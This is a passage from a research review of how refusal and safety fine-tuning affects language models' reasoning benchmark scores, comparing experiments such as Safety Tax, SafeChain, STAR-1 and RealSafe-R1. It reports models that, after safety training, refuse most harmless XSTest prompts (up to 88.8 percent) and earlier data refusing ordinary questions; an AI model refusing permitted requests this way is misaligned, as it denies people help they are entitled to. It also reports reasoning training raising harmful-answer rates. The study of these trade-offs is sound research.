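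The rest of the data may matter more. GoatChat and Guanaco consist of conversations, while Tulu2Mix also has 100,000 examples from FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks. Half of those examples show worked reasoning, and they include GSM8K's own training problems. Ivison and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B scored 50.4 on MMLU, 34.0 on GSM8K and 48.5 on BBH after training on all of Tulu2Mix, compared with 47.8, 20.0 and 41.5 after training only on ShareGPT conversations. Practice on exam-like tasks, which a chat-only dataset lacks, could plausibly keep a model answering exam questions normally even if it also learns to refuse other prompts.

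Training on chats can also lower a score by changing the form of the model's answers. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the original LLaMA 13B scored 37.1 on BBH when it had to answer directly, and only 23.1 after training on ShareGPT. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the same training raised the score from 39.3 to 40.4, so the model had evidently not become worse at the tasks. Some of the gaps in the 2023 experiment could have a similar cause, because it required an exact match with the reference answer.

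The kind of refusal is another plausible explanation. WildJailbreak's refusals are to plainly harmful requests, whereas Bekbayev and colleagues describe many of their refused prompts as not inappropriate. Training on refusals of ordinary questions seems much more likely to affect scores on an exam like MMLU. Tulu2Mix's refusals are closer to those of Bekbayev and colleagues, since many probably came from ChatGPT conversations, but they made up a much smaller share of the data. The keyword filter also probably missed some, which would make the models trained on the filtered and unfiltered data more alike and the measured effect too small. None of the later experiments deliberately added refusals of ordinary questions, so this explanation remains untested.

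The 2023 gap could also be partly due to an unlucky run. MMLU scores varied little across the 24 smaller runs in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but those models trained for thousands of updates at a learning rate of 2e-5. The 2023 models had a learning rate five times as high and probably only 140 to 210 updates. That is closer to the training in *Refuse without Refusal*, where MMLU moved by as much as 7 points for no clear reason. The 2023 batches were eight times as large as the ones in that study, which should have made training steadier, but repeated runs of both 2023 models would be needed to measure by how much.

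## Results when safety training follows reasoning training

When safety training follows reasoning training, the measured loss ranges from nothing to about half of the model's reasoning score. The largest losses come from training on refusals with little or no reasoning before them. Training on refusals that follow a long chain of thought usually lowers the score by a few points at most.

### Why safety data often comes last

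Reasoning training tends to undo some of the safety training a model already had. Huang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful prompts to the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct and to two reasoning models built from it, s1.1-32B and LIMO. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of the prompts, s1.1-32B to 60.4 percent, and LIMO to 29.5 percent. The measure is broad enough that one answer counted as harmful because it supplied a Spanish swear word.

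The pattern also appears in other models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, is substantially less safe than the company's chat model, DeepSeek-V3. A developer who adds safety data before reasoning training therefore risks losing much of the data's effect.

Many researchers have to do safety training after reasoning training, because they start from a reasoning model that someone else has trained. Much of the work on such models that Wang and colleagues survey uses SFT alone.

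DeepSeek also put safety training late when it trained R1. Its last stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers instead of giving it answers to copy, and aimed to improve reasoning and safety at the same time. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler version that used only SFT on safety data. They leave open whether their results also apply to reinforcement learning.

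### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs, updating all of its parameters at a learning rate of 5e-5. They mixed in no reasoning data. They ran the experiment once with each of two datasets, which differ mainly in the reasoning the model learns to produce before it refuses.

They built the first dataset, DirectRefusal, by taking harmful prompts with ready-made refusals and putting the same thought before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" One of the prompts is "Say something bad".

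The second is a sample from SafeChain, a dataset in which the thoughts are long and depend on the prompt. For example, one user asks for classified information about FBI investigations. The thought is several paragraphs long and covers why someone might ask, the relevant law and how to word the refusal. SafeChain also contains harmless prompts, but Huang and colleagues used only harmful ones.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
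|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct (chat model) | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it more than cancelled the measured benefit of the reasoning training, leaving the model below the original chat model on all three benchmarks. The safety training took ten minutes on eight H200 processors. The loss is too large to be due to chance, since the fall on MATH500 alone is nearly 17 times its standard error.

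The 7.1-point loss after SafeChain is less certain. Three of AIME24's 30 problems account for 3.3 points of it. The standard error of the average is about 4.5 points if the two models' results are treated as independent, and about 3.2 points if they have the typical correlation of 0.5. With the smaller standard error, the loss is statistically significant, but its plausible range is still roughly 1 to 13 points.

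Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models, using only GPQA Diamond. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B below), one of several smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Its score fell from 55.6 to 40.4 after DirectRefusal but only to 54.5 after SafeChain, which is two fewer correct answers than before safety training. The other, LIMO, fell from 49.5 to 34.8 after DirectRefusal and to 41.4 after SafeChain.

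DirectRefusal was therefore costly for all three models, whereas the cost of SafeChain ranged from 1.0 to 8.1 points. (Xie and colleagues later repeated the comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model.)

Huang and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off, in which a model becomes safer but loses reasoning ability. The LIMO result doesn't fit this well. After training on SafeChain, LIMO scored 8.1 points lower on GPQA Diamond, yet its rate of harmful answers didn't fall, going from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

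### Reports of little or no loss

Three other groups built safety datasets for reasoning models in 2025 and reported that their own data did little or no harm to reasoning. All three tested DeepSeek's distilled models, in sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version, R1-8B, is based on Llama, and the others they tested are based on Qwen.

#### SafeChain

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter distilled model answer each of 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak five times. They kept a prompt only if a classifier judged all five answers safe, then chose one of the answers at random. The finished dataset has 40,000 examples, and 55 percent of the prompts are harmless.

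For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts with safe GPT-3.5 answers, which have no long chain of thought. They trained both versions for two epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5.

| Benchmark | R1-7B before | R1-7B, SafeChain | R1-7B, GPT-3.5 answers | R1-8B before | R1-8B, SafeChain | R1-8B, GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
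| MATH500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME24 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38.9 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |

After training on SafeChain, the average over the six benchmarks rose from 53.6 to 58.2 for R1-7B and from 48.5 to 54.3 for R1-8B. Most of this improvement is probably not real. R1-7B's HumanEval score rose by more than 20 points with either set of answers, and other researchers have reported scores of 73.8 and 89.6 for the same model without safety training. The starting score of 39.0 therefore looks like the result of a scoring problem that fine-tuning happened to reduce, perhaps by changing the format of the answers.

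R1-8B's improvement on AIME24, from 5 problems to 13, also started from an unusually low score. In three other studies, the model scored between 33 and 51 percent before any further training.

The remaining results still suggest that SafeChain did little damage. GSM8K and LiveCodeBench scores changed by at most 1.5 points, and MATH500 scores fell by at most 3.4. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers more than halved both models' LiveCodeBench scores, but it also made the models much safer. R1-7B gave safe answers to 95.2 percent of the harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark after this training, compared with 53.4 percent after training on SafeChain and 36.4 percent before training on either.

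#### STAR-1

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) sought a larger gain in safety from far fewer examples. They gave DeepSeek-R1 about 41,000 harmful prompts, each with a written safety policy to reason about. GPT-4o then scored the responses for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. Of these, 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut them to 1,000 while keeping a range of topics and sources.

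After five epochs of safety training at a learning rate of 1e-5, the average reasoning score of five models across five benchmarks fell by 1.1 points. R1-7B lost the most, 3.0 points, while R1-32B gained 1.3. The share of safe answers from R1-32B rose from 68.4 to 96.1 percent.

The same researchers tested SafeChain on two models. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered the average score of R1-7B only from 60.4 to 59.7, but lowered that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 44.2 to 40.0. Training on a random sample of 1,000 examples gave averages of 60.6 for R1-7B and 41.3 for the smaller model.

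An outside test of STAR-1 found somewhat larger losses than its developers had reported. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a fall from 45.9 to 43.5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 65.5 to 61.5 for R1-7B, losses of 2.4 and 4.0 points. The developers had reported losses of 1.2 and 3.0 points, though on a different mix of benchmarks.

Sun and colleagues also report a loss of 4.7 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, but this figure is doubtful. Three of the five scores after STAR-1 training (88.6, 79.9 and 65.9) match those in the original STAR-1 paper exactly, but the scores before training do not. The comparison may therefore combine results from two test set-ups.

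#### RealSafe-R1

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained each model on 15,000 refusals for one epoch, but at the lowest learning rate of the three groups, 5e-6. To produce the refusals, they told DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks as it reasoned and to refuse clearly if it found any, and they discarded every answer that didn't refuse.

The published averages are nearly the same or slightly higher after safety training, but they include TruthfulQA, where every model gained 3 to 8 points. Those gains hid small losses elsewhere, so the table averages only the other four benchmarks (MATH500, AIME24, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench). It also shows how many harmless XSTest prompts each model refused outright.

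| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 40.8 | 38.8 | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| R1-7B | 59.5 | 58.5 | 8.4% | 88.8% |
| R1-8B | 55.4 | 54.6 | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| R1-14B | 68.0 | 69.1 | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| R1-32B | 71.0 | 69.9 | 4.8% | 18.8% |

Four of the five models lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points, and one gained 1.2. LiveCodeBench scores fell in all five, by one to six problems out of 166, which may reflect a small real loss in programming ability. Scores on each of the other three benchmarks did not fall in at least one model.

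The over-refusal figures are much more worrying than the reasoning scores. After safety training, R1-7B refused almost nine in ten harmless prompts that looked dangerous, yet its MATH500 score rose from 93.7 to 94.9. A model can evidently become far too cautious about alarming words and still solve mathematics problems as well as before. In mixed training, the model whose safety prompts were all harmful also became over-cautious but kept its benchmark scores.

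### Six kinds of thought before a refusal

The studies so far differ in too many ways to show which feature of the data matters. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained four models on 1,000 safety examples plus 100 harmless ones, and varied the thought before the safe answer. The table shows the average over MATH500, AIME24 and LiveCodeBench.

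| Thought in the safety examples | R1-7B | R1-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.4 | 47.2 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1's ordinary reasoning | 58.8 | 45.1 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the RealSafe-R1 instruction | 58.6 | 46.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse at once if it sees a risk | 58.9 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 59.7 | 42.8 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
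| A fixed check against eight categories of harm | 57.4 | 45.3 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Empty thought and a fixed refusal | 58.4 | 44.3 | 66.8 | 54.4 |

R1-7B and R1-32B stayed within about two points of their starting scores, or improved, when the safety training examples included any thought. Even GPT-4o's short reasoning and the fixed check did about as well on these two models as DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning.

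R1-8B and Qwen3-14B lost more in some arms, up to 5.3 points. The R1-8B results deserve less weight because the original model scored only 63.8 on MATH500 in this study, compared with 81.0 to 91.3 in the three studies above. The test set-up may have lowered its scores, for example by limiting the length of answers.

In this outside test, the four models' scores changed by +0.2, −0.9, 0.0 and +2.1 points with the RealSafe-R1 instruction, which supports its developers' claim of little loss.

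Only the empty thought caused a severe loss, and it did so in just two models, each on a different benchmark. R1-32B fell from 92.2 to 52.2 on MATH500 but rose slightly on LiveCodeBench, from 56.6 to 58.4. Qwen3-14B lost only 1.8 points on MATH500 but fell from 63.9 to 25.9 on LiveCodeBench. If the training had damaged general reasoning ability, both models should have done clearly worse on both benchmarks.

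R1-7B's reasoning did not decline on average, but the model hardly learned to refuse. Attacks succeeded against it 63.3 percent of the time both before and after the safety training.

### What could explain the disagreement

The table shows the main results. The studies average scores over different benchmarks, so only the change from before to after safety training is comparable between them. Huang and colleagues' scores for R1-32B and LIMO are for GPQA Diamond alone.

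| Study and safety data | Model | Safety examples | Epochs | Learning rate | Data mixed in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 5 | 5e-5 | None | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues: SafeChain | s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 5 | 5e-5 | None | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Huang and colleagues: DirectRefusal | R1-32B | 1,000 | 5 | 5e-5 | None | 55.6 | 40.4 |
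| Huang and colleagues: SafeChain | R1-32B | 1,000 | 5 | 5e-5 | None | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Huang and colleagues: SafeChain | LIMO | 1,000 | 5 | 5e-5 | None | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues: SafeChain | R1-8B | 17,888 | 2 | 1e-5 | 22,112 harmless prompts | 48.5 | 54.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues: GPT-3.5 answers | R1-8B | 17,888 | 2 | 1e-5 | 22,112 harmless prompts | 48.5 | 42.3 |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues: STAR-1 | R1-7B | 1,000 | 5 | 1e-5 | None | 60.4 | 57.4 |
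| Wang, Tu and colleagues: STAR-1 | R1-32B | 1,000 | 5 | 1e-5 | None | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues: RealSafe-R1 | R1-32B | 15,000 | 1 | 5e-6 | None | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues: RealSafe-R1 instruction | R1-32B | 1,000 | – | – | 100 harmless prompts | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues: empty thought | R1-32B | 1,000 | – | – | 100 harmless prompts | 73.5 | 54.4 |

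The best-supported explanation is the form of the safety answers. Three groups used the same models to compare answers that included reasoning with answers that had little or none, and all three found much larger losses in reasoning ability with the second kind. The evidence from the SafeChain study is especially clear because both kinds of answers responded to the same prompts.

The learning rate probably matters too. STAR-1 and DirectRefusal both trained R1-32B on 1,000 harmful prompts for five epochs, and the model started at about 56 on GPQA Diamond in both studies. It scored 61.6 after STAR-1 and 40.4 after DirectRefusal, which used a learning rate five times as high.

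But a high learning rate alone doesn't cause a large loss, since the same model lost only 1.0 point when trained on SafeChain at the higher rate. A large loss can also occur at a low rate, as it did with the GPT-3.5 answers at 1e-5. Training on DirectRefusal at 1e-5 would show how much the rate contributed.

The total amount of safety training does not seem to explain much of the harm to reasoning. STAR-1 took about 40 parameter updates and RealSafe-R1 about 120. The full SafeChain run took around 10,000, if the listed batch of two examples on each of four processors is the whole batch, yet it did no obvious harm.

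Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA Diamond scores of s1.1-32B and LIMO by 7 or 8 points but lowered R1-32B's by only 1, and differences between the starting models may explain why. Huang and colleagues suggest that R1-32B lost less because the SafeChain answers came from a closely related DeepSeek model. Another possibility is that s1.1-32B and LIMO had more fragile reasoning skills. They learned to reason from only about 1,000 and 817 examples, so another 1,000 examples of something else might easily disturb what they learned. DeepSeek used far more data for its distilled models. The two explanations are hard to separate, and each gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance may also have played a part.

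Harmless prompts in the safety data don't seem to determine how much reasoning ability a model loses. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 contain none, and their losses were small. Zhang, Loye and colleagues added 100 harmless examples, all with full reasoning, but the empty-thought refusals still weakened R1-32B's reasoning. When Wang, Tu and colleagues added up to 915 harmless examples to STAR-1, the average reasoning score of two models rose from 56.3 to 57.2, a gain well within the noise.

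How often a model refuses doesn't predict how much its reasoning declines either. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, the RealSafe-R1 model refused 65 percent of harmless prompts on average, the STAR-1 model 35 percent and the SafeChain model 2 percent, but RealSafe-R1's loss in reasoning was not clearly the largest of the three.

Losses of one to four points are hard to rank because these studies generally report one training run for each arm. The three groups that tested their own datasets also had an interest in reporting small losses, and outside tests of STAR-1 and SafeChain found somewhat larger ones. These problems could not account for a fall of 20 or 30 points.

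### The order of two kinds of refusal

Training order can matter even when the data stays the same. Son and colleagues trained three chat models on two kinds of refusal data, one after the other. They used knowledge data to teach the models to decline questions they couldn't answer reliably, and safety data to teach them to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. Each stage used full fine-tuning for three epochs at a learning rate of 2e-6.

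| Training | Llama 3 8B: MMLU | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B: MMLU | Gemma 2 9B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 62.6 | 71.2 | 47.6 |
| Knowledge data only | 65.5 | 42.3 | 70.8 | 37.5 | 65.2 | 45.2 |
| Safety data only | 57.4 | 50.3 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 56.7 | 50.9 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 51.8 |
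| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 45.3 |
| Both in one run | 55.4 | 52.3 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 46.3 |

Training on safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second lowered every score. MMLU scores fell by 7.5 to 16.3 points, and Llama's GSM8K score fell by 30.2 points. The reverse order kept MMLU scores within 1.6 points of the original and raised GSM8K scores in all three models.

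Training worked better when the safety data came last, so a final safety stage is not harmful in itself. Knowledge refusals seem to damage arithmetic more than the safety data does. Training on them alone cut GSM8K scores by more than 20 points in Llama and Qwen, and safety training afterwards restored the scores. Part of that recovery may come from the safety data's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

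Combining the two datasets in a single run did worse than training on knowledge and then safety. Mixed training may have worked well in other runs because they also included hundreds of thousands of general examples, whereas both datasets here were about when to refuse.

These were ordinary chat models, so the size of the effect may differ for reasoning models. Many refusals may also have contributed to the lower scores. When safety training came before knowledge training, Llama declined 49.5 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 30.5 percent in the reverse order. It also refused 74.8 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 15.2 percent in the reverse order. Son and colleagues report only accuracy for MMLU and GSM8K, so some of the 30-point fall in arithmetic could come from problems that Llama declined to solve.

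## Explaining a drop in reasoning scores

Reasoning scores could fall after training on refusals for at least six reasons, and more than one probably applies. The largest losses from sequential training seem to depend more on how the refusals are written than on their being refusals. The smaller gap in the 2023 experiment could come from the refusals or from other poor answers that the filter removed with them.

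### Text unlike the model's own

Most safety data comes from other models or from people, so its wording differs from what the model being trained would write. Xie and colleagues suspect that this difference causes the drop in reasoning known as the safety tax, because training on text unlike its own pulls the model away from its usual way of writing, including how it works through mathematics. If they are right, putting the same refusals in the model's own words should reduce the drop.

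They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, with DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and a third dataset, R1-ACT. R1-ACT has 959 examples, 100 of them harmless. Each thought begins with a restatement of the request and a judgment of whether it is harmful. A solution follows if the request is harmless. Otherwise, the thought ends with a fixed sentence and the final answer is empty.

The researchers had s1.1-7B rewrite each thought, and then each answer, in its own words. They kept the original if the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or contained comments about the rewriting task. They used the same number of epochs and the same learning rate as in the Safety Tax experiment.

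| Safety data | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3% |
| STAR-1, original | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1% |
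| R1-ACT, original | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost with DirectRefusal and 21.2 of the 36.7 lost with R1-ACT, and the models stayed almost as safe. It recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost with STAR-1. Models trained on the three rewritten datasets still lost between 9 and 16 points, so foreign wording is at most part of the cause. Unreliable scoring in parts of this study may also explain some of the differences.

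The result held for s1.1-32B, where the average over four benchmarks fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original DirectRefusal data and to 60.1 with the rewritten version. The run with the original data nearly repeats the Safety Tax experiment, using the same model and dataset. The GPQA Diamond score after training was 35.4 in both studies, but the MATH500 score was 74.4 in this run and 48.8 in the Safety Tax experiment. The size of the loss is therefore quite uncertain even for the best-known example of the safety tax.

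#### Two scaling experiments

When Xie and colleagues increased the number of unrewritten DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. In a second experiment, they kept the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from zero to 100 percent, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent.

Both experiments include a run on 600 unrewritten examples, but the model scored 16.4 percent after that run in one experiment and 29.0 percent in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference or name the benchmark used for either score. The scores could come from different tests. After training on all 1,000 examples, the model scored 10.2 on MATH500 and 26.6 on GSM8K, so 16.4 and 29.0 would be plausible scores on those tests after training on 600.

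Alternatively, both could be MATH500 scores from different subsets of the data or different training runs. All four figures are multiples of 0.2, as scores on 500 problems must be, and 66.4 is close to the full rewritten dataset's MATH500 score of 65.6. If so, two runs of the same arm differed by 12.6 points, almost five times the standard error from the choice of questions. The 37-point gain from rewriting would still be about three times this difference, but smaller changes along either curve would be weak evidence of an effect.

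#### Whether foreign wording is the cause

In both experiments, accuracy rose and fell with the similarity between the fine-tuned model's answers and the original model's answers. The researchers measured similarity by shared words and by meaning, and they treat this correlation as evidence for their hypothesis. But they measured similarity on answers to MATH500 problems, 81 percent of which the original model solved. A fine-tuned model that stops solving those problems will also give answers less like the original's. The drop in similarity therefore partly reflects the drop in accuracy, and can't show what caused it.

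Rewriting changes more than the source of the words. In DirectRefusal, it replaces one thought repeated 1,000 times with varied thoughts, and the variety could be what helps. It can also change the length and content. In one example, the user asks how to sell cannabis online, and the rewritten refusal adds specific suggestions for legal products.

The rewritten text isn't necessarily closer to the model's own reasoning, either. One original STAR-1 thought begins "Okay, so the user is asking", much like a thought from s1.1-32B that Huang and colleagues reprint. Its rewritten version is a terse summary with labels for the decision and the plan. A model may write differently when it paraphrases a thought than when it reasons about a request, which might be why rewriting STAR-1 helped so little.

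A better test is to measure how foreign the data is to the model before training. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) did this with perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average SFT loss per token, so more predictable text has a lower perplexity. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for refusals the model had written itself. Yet training on STAR-1 left the model's reasoning average almost unchanged (64.9 before, 65.0 after), and training on its own text gave 64.4, so foreign text evidently doesn't always weaken reasoning.

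The same researchers used LoRA to train seven models on several safety datasets. The table shows the change in average score across AIME24, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused after training on DirectRefusal.

| Model | Average before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Over-refusal after DirectRefusal |
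|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −3.3 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.2 | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +2.5 | 37.6% |
| R1-1.5B | 53.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 8.4% |
| R1-7B | 69.2 | −1.5 | +0.1 | −1.0 | 43.6% |
| R1-8B | 67.7 | −4.7 | −3.6 | −3.2 | 50.0% |
| Average change | | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.9 | |

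When the models trained on data they had written themselves, their scores rose by 1.1 points on average, which is 2.0 to 2.6 points better than with the three outside datasets. This difference supports the hypothesis but suggests a much smaller effect than in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues gives stronger support. They had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-1.5B, each write safety data for the other. Both models lost reasoning ability, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. R1-1.5B is the weaker reasoner, and its data included answers to harmless prompts, so Qwen may have learned to reason less well from those answers. That can't explain the loss in R1-1.5B, which learned from the stronger model.

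There is also some evidence of drift in a model that handles images as well as text. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports that safety data from outside teachers shifted the model's parameters and outputs and made it refuse more harmless requests, though over-refusal is a different problem from weaker reasoning.

### Less thinking before the answer

Reasoning models owe much of their accuracy to long chains of thought. If every safety example has a short chain of thought, the model may learn to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. Training on refusals with a fixed, short chain of thought should then lower scores much more than training on refusals with long reasoning, especially on problems that take many steps. Ordinary chat models should lose little accuracy, because they don't produce long chains of thought.

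In the Safety Tax experiment, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning scores of all three models more than SafeChain did, which fits this explanation well. In the rewriting experiment, the original DirectRefusal dataset lowered scores by 39 points and the original STAR-1 dataset by 17, which partly fits too.

Lee and colleagues ran a more direct test by deleting the thoughts from the refusals their models had written but keeping the thoughts in the answers to harmless prompts. After training, R1-8B's average score was 64.1 when the refusals had no thoughts and 67.6 when they did. For Qwen3-0.6B, the scores were 42.0 and 44.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt a model's reasoning habits, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. Removing the thoughts lowered the scores, as predicted, but by far too little to explain a loss of 30 or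 40 points.

Several other results suggest that short thoughts are not enough to cause a large loss:

- R1-ACT has a reasoned thought before each refusal, yet it cost s1.1-7B nearly as much as DirectRefusal did.
- In the published example of rewritten DirectRefusal data, the thought is still only one sentence long ("For safety, I must not answer this question"), but the rewritten dataset did much less damage.
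- With LoRA, DirectRefusal and SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by the same average amount, 1.5 points.
- Short thoughts from GPT-4o cost little in the study by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, and even empty thoughts caused a severe loss in only two of four models.

The losses can also be too large to explain by shorter reasoning alone. A reasoning model that only stopped thinking at length should still do about as well as an ordinary chat model. Xie and colleagues found that the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.4 on GSM8K, while s1.1-7B scored only 26.6 after DirectRefusal training. One possible reason is that training on brief refusals also discouraged the model from showing its working in the answer itself, as chat models usually do.

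A narrower explanation fits better. Intensive training on examples that all have the same thought, or no thought, may teach some models to skip thinking, while training on varied short thoughts mostly doesn't. Counting the tokens in a model's thoughts on benchmark problems before and after safety training would show whether it has started skipping thinking.

### Declined test questions

If a model loses points by declining test questions, its accuracy on the questions it does answer should stay about the same. The models that refuse the most harmless prompts should also lose the most points, and scores should fall more on questions about medicine or law than on algebra.

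Over-refusal also predicts the loss in reasoning poorly in most of these results. After training on STAR-1, s1.1-7B refused 51 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts and averaged 40.7 on reasoning. After training on R1-ACT, it refused only 19 percent but averaged 21.1. Qwen3-1.7B refused 62 percent of the harmless prompts after DirectRefusal and lost less than a point on reasoning. But the two models that lost the most from DirectRefusal in Lee and colleagues' table refused at least half of the harmless prompts, so there may be a weak relationship.

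The two models that lost the most from empty thoughts were not especially cautious either. In Zhang, Loye and colleagues' results, R1-32B refused 3.3 percent of harmless XSTest prompts and Qwen3-14B refused 4.0 percent. It would be strange for R1-32B to answer nearly all of these alarming-looking questions and then decline enough mathematics problems to lose 40 points on MATH500. (The training data did include 100 other harmless XSTest prompts, which probably kept these rates low.)

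Refusals may still explain part of the DirectRefusal result for s1.1-7B. Xie and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models often repeated phrases such as "I should not answer this question" on XSTest, and use this to explain the low word overlap on MATH500. The paper doesn't report how often the models wrote such phrases in reply to mathematics problems, but if they did, some of the lost points came from refusals or abandoned thoughts.

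Growing reluctance to answer seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, though. s1.1-7B refused 48 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts after only ten DirectRefusal examples and 50 percent after 1,000, but accuracy fell by 40 points between 100 and 600 examples.

### Answers that teach nothing

Bekbayev and colleagues argue that aligned answers teach the model nothing useful and encourage it to be passive. If they are right, reasoning should get steadily worse the more refusals a dataset contains. The wording of the refusals should matter little, and other uninformative answers should do similar damage.

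When refusals were mixed with ordinary training data, MMLU scores stayed flat even with 100,000 refusals added. Those runs kept all the ordinary answers, so they mainly test whether training on refusals makes a model passive. Replacing useful answers with refusals could still weaken reasoning.

In the sequential training run from 100 to 600 DirectRefusal examples, the harm to reasoning grew as examples were added. But rewording the refusals, without changing their number, more than doubled accuracy, even though the model was still learning to decline the same requests. A few added suggestions may have made the rewritten answers slightly more informative, but probably not enough to explain the 37-point gain. The more informative answers in *Refuse without Refusal*, which gave only a reason for declining, also did not consistently help reasoning.

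The drop in reasoning scores also doesn't match how much the model learns about refusing. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe answers from 38.3 to 89.3 percent, so the model learned most of what it would about refusing very early. If learning to refuse caused the drop, most of it should have come early too.

In all of these experiments, most of the refused requests were harmful. The explanation remains more plausible for the 2023 data, where many of the refused requests were ordinary questions.

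### Other poor data in the same rows

The filter in the 2023 experiment may have raised the scores by removing other bad data, such as confused questions and half-finished answers, along with the refusals. If so, removing equally poor rows without refusals would help just as much, and adding well-written refusals to clean data would do no harm. The second prediction is roughly what happened when researchers added WildJailbreak to the filtered Tulu2Mix.

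A filter can select for more than its target. The gradient filter that Reddy and colleagues ran on Tülu 3 removed 7.9 percent of NuminaMath, a mathematics source, but 19.4 percent of another source based on GSM8K. A language model that judged the same rows by their content removed about 15.5 percent of each.

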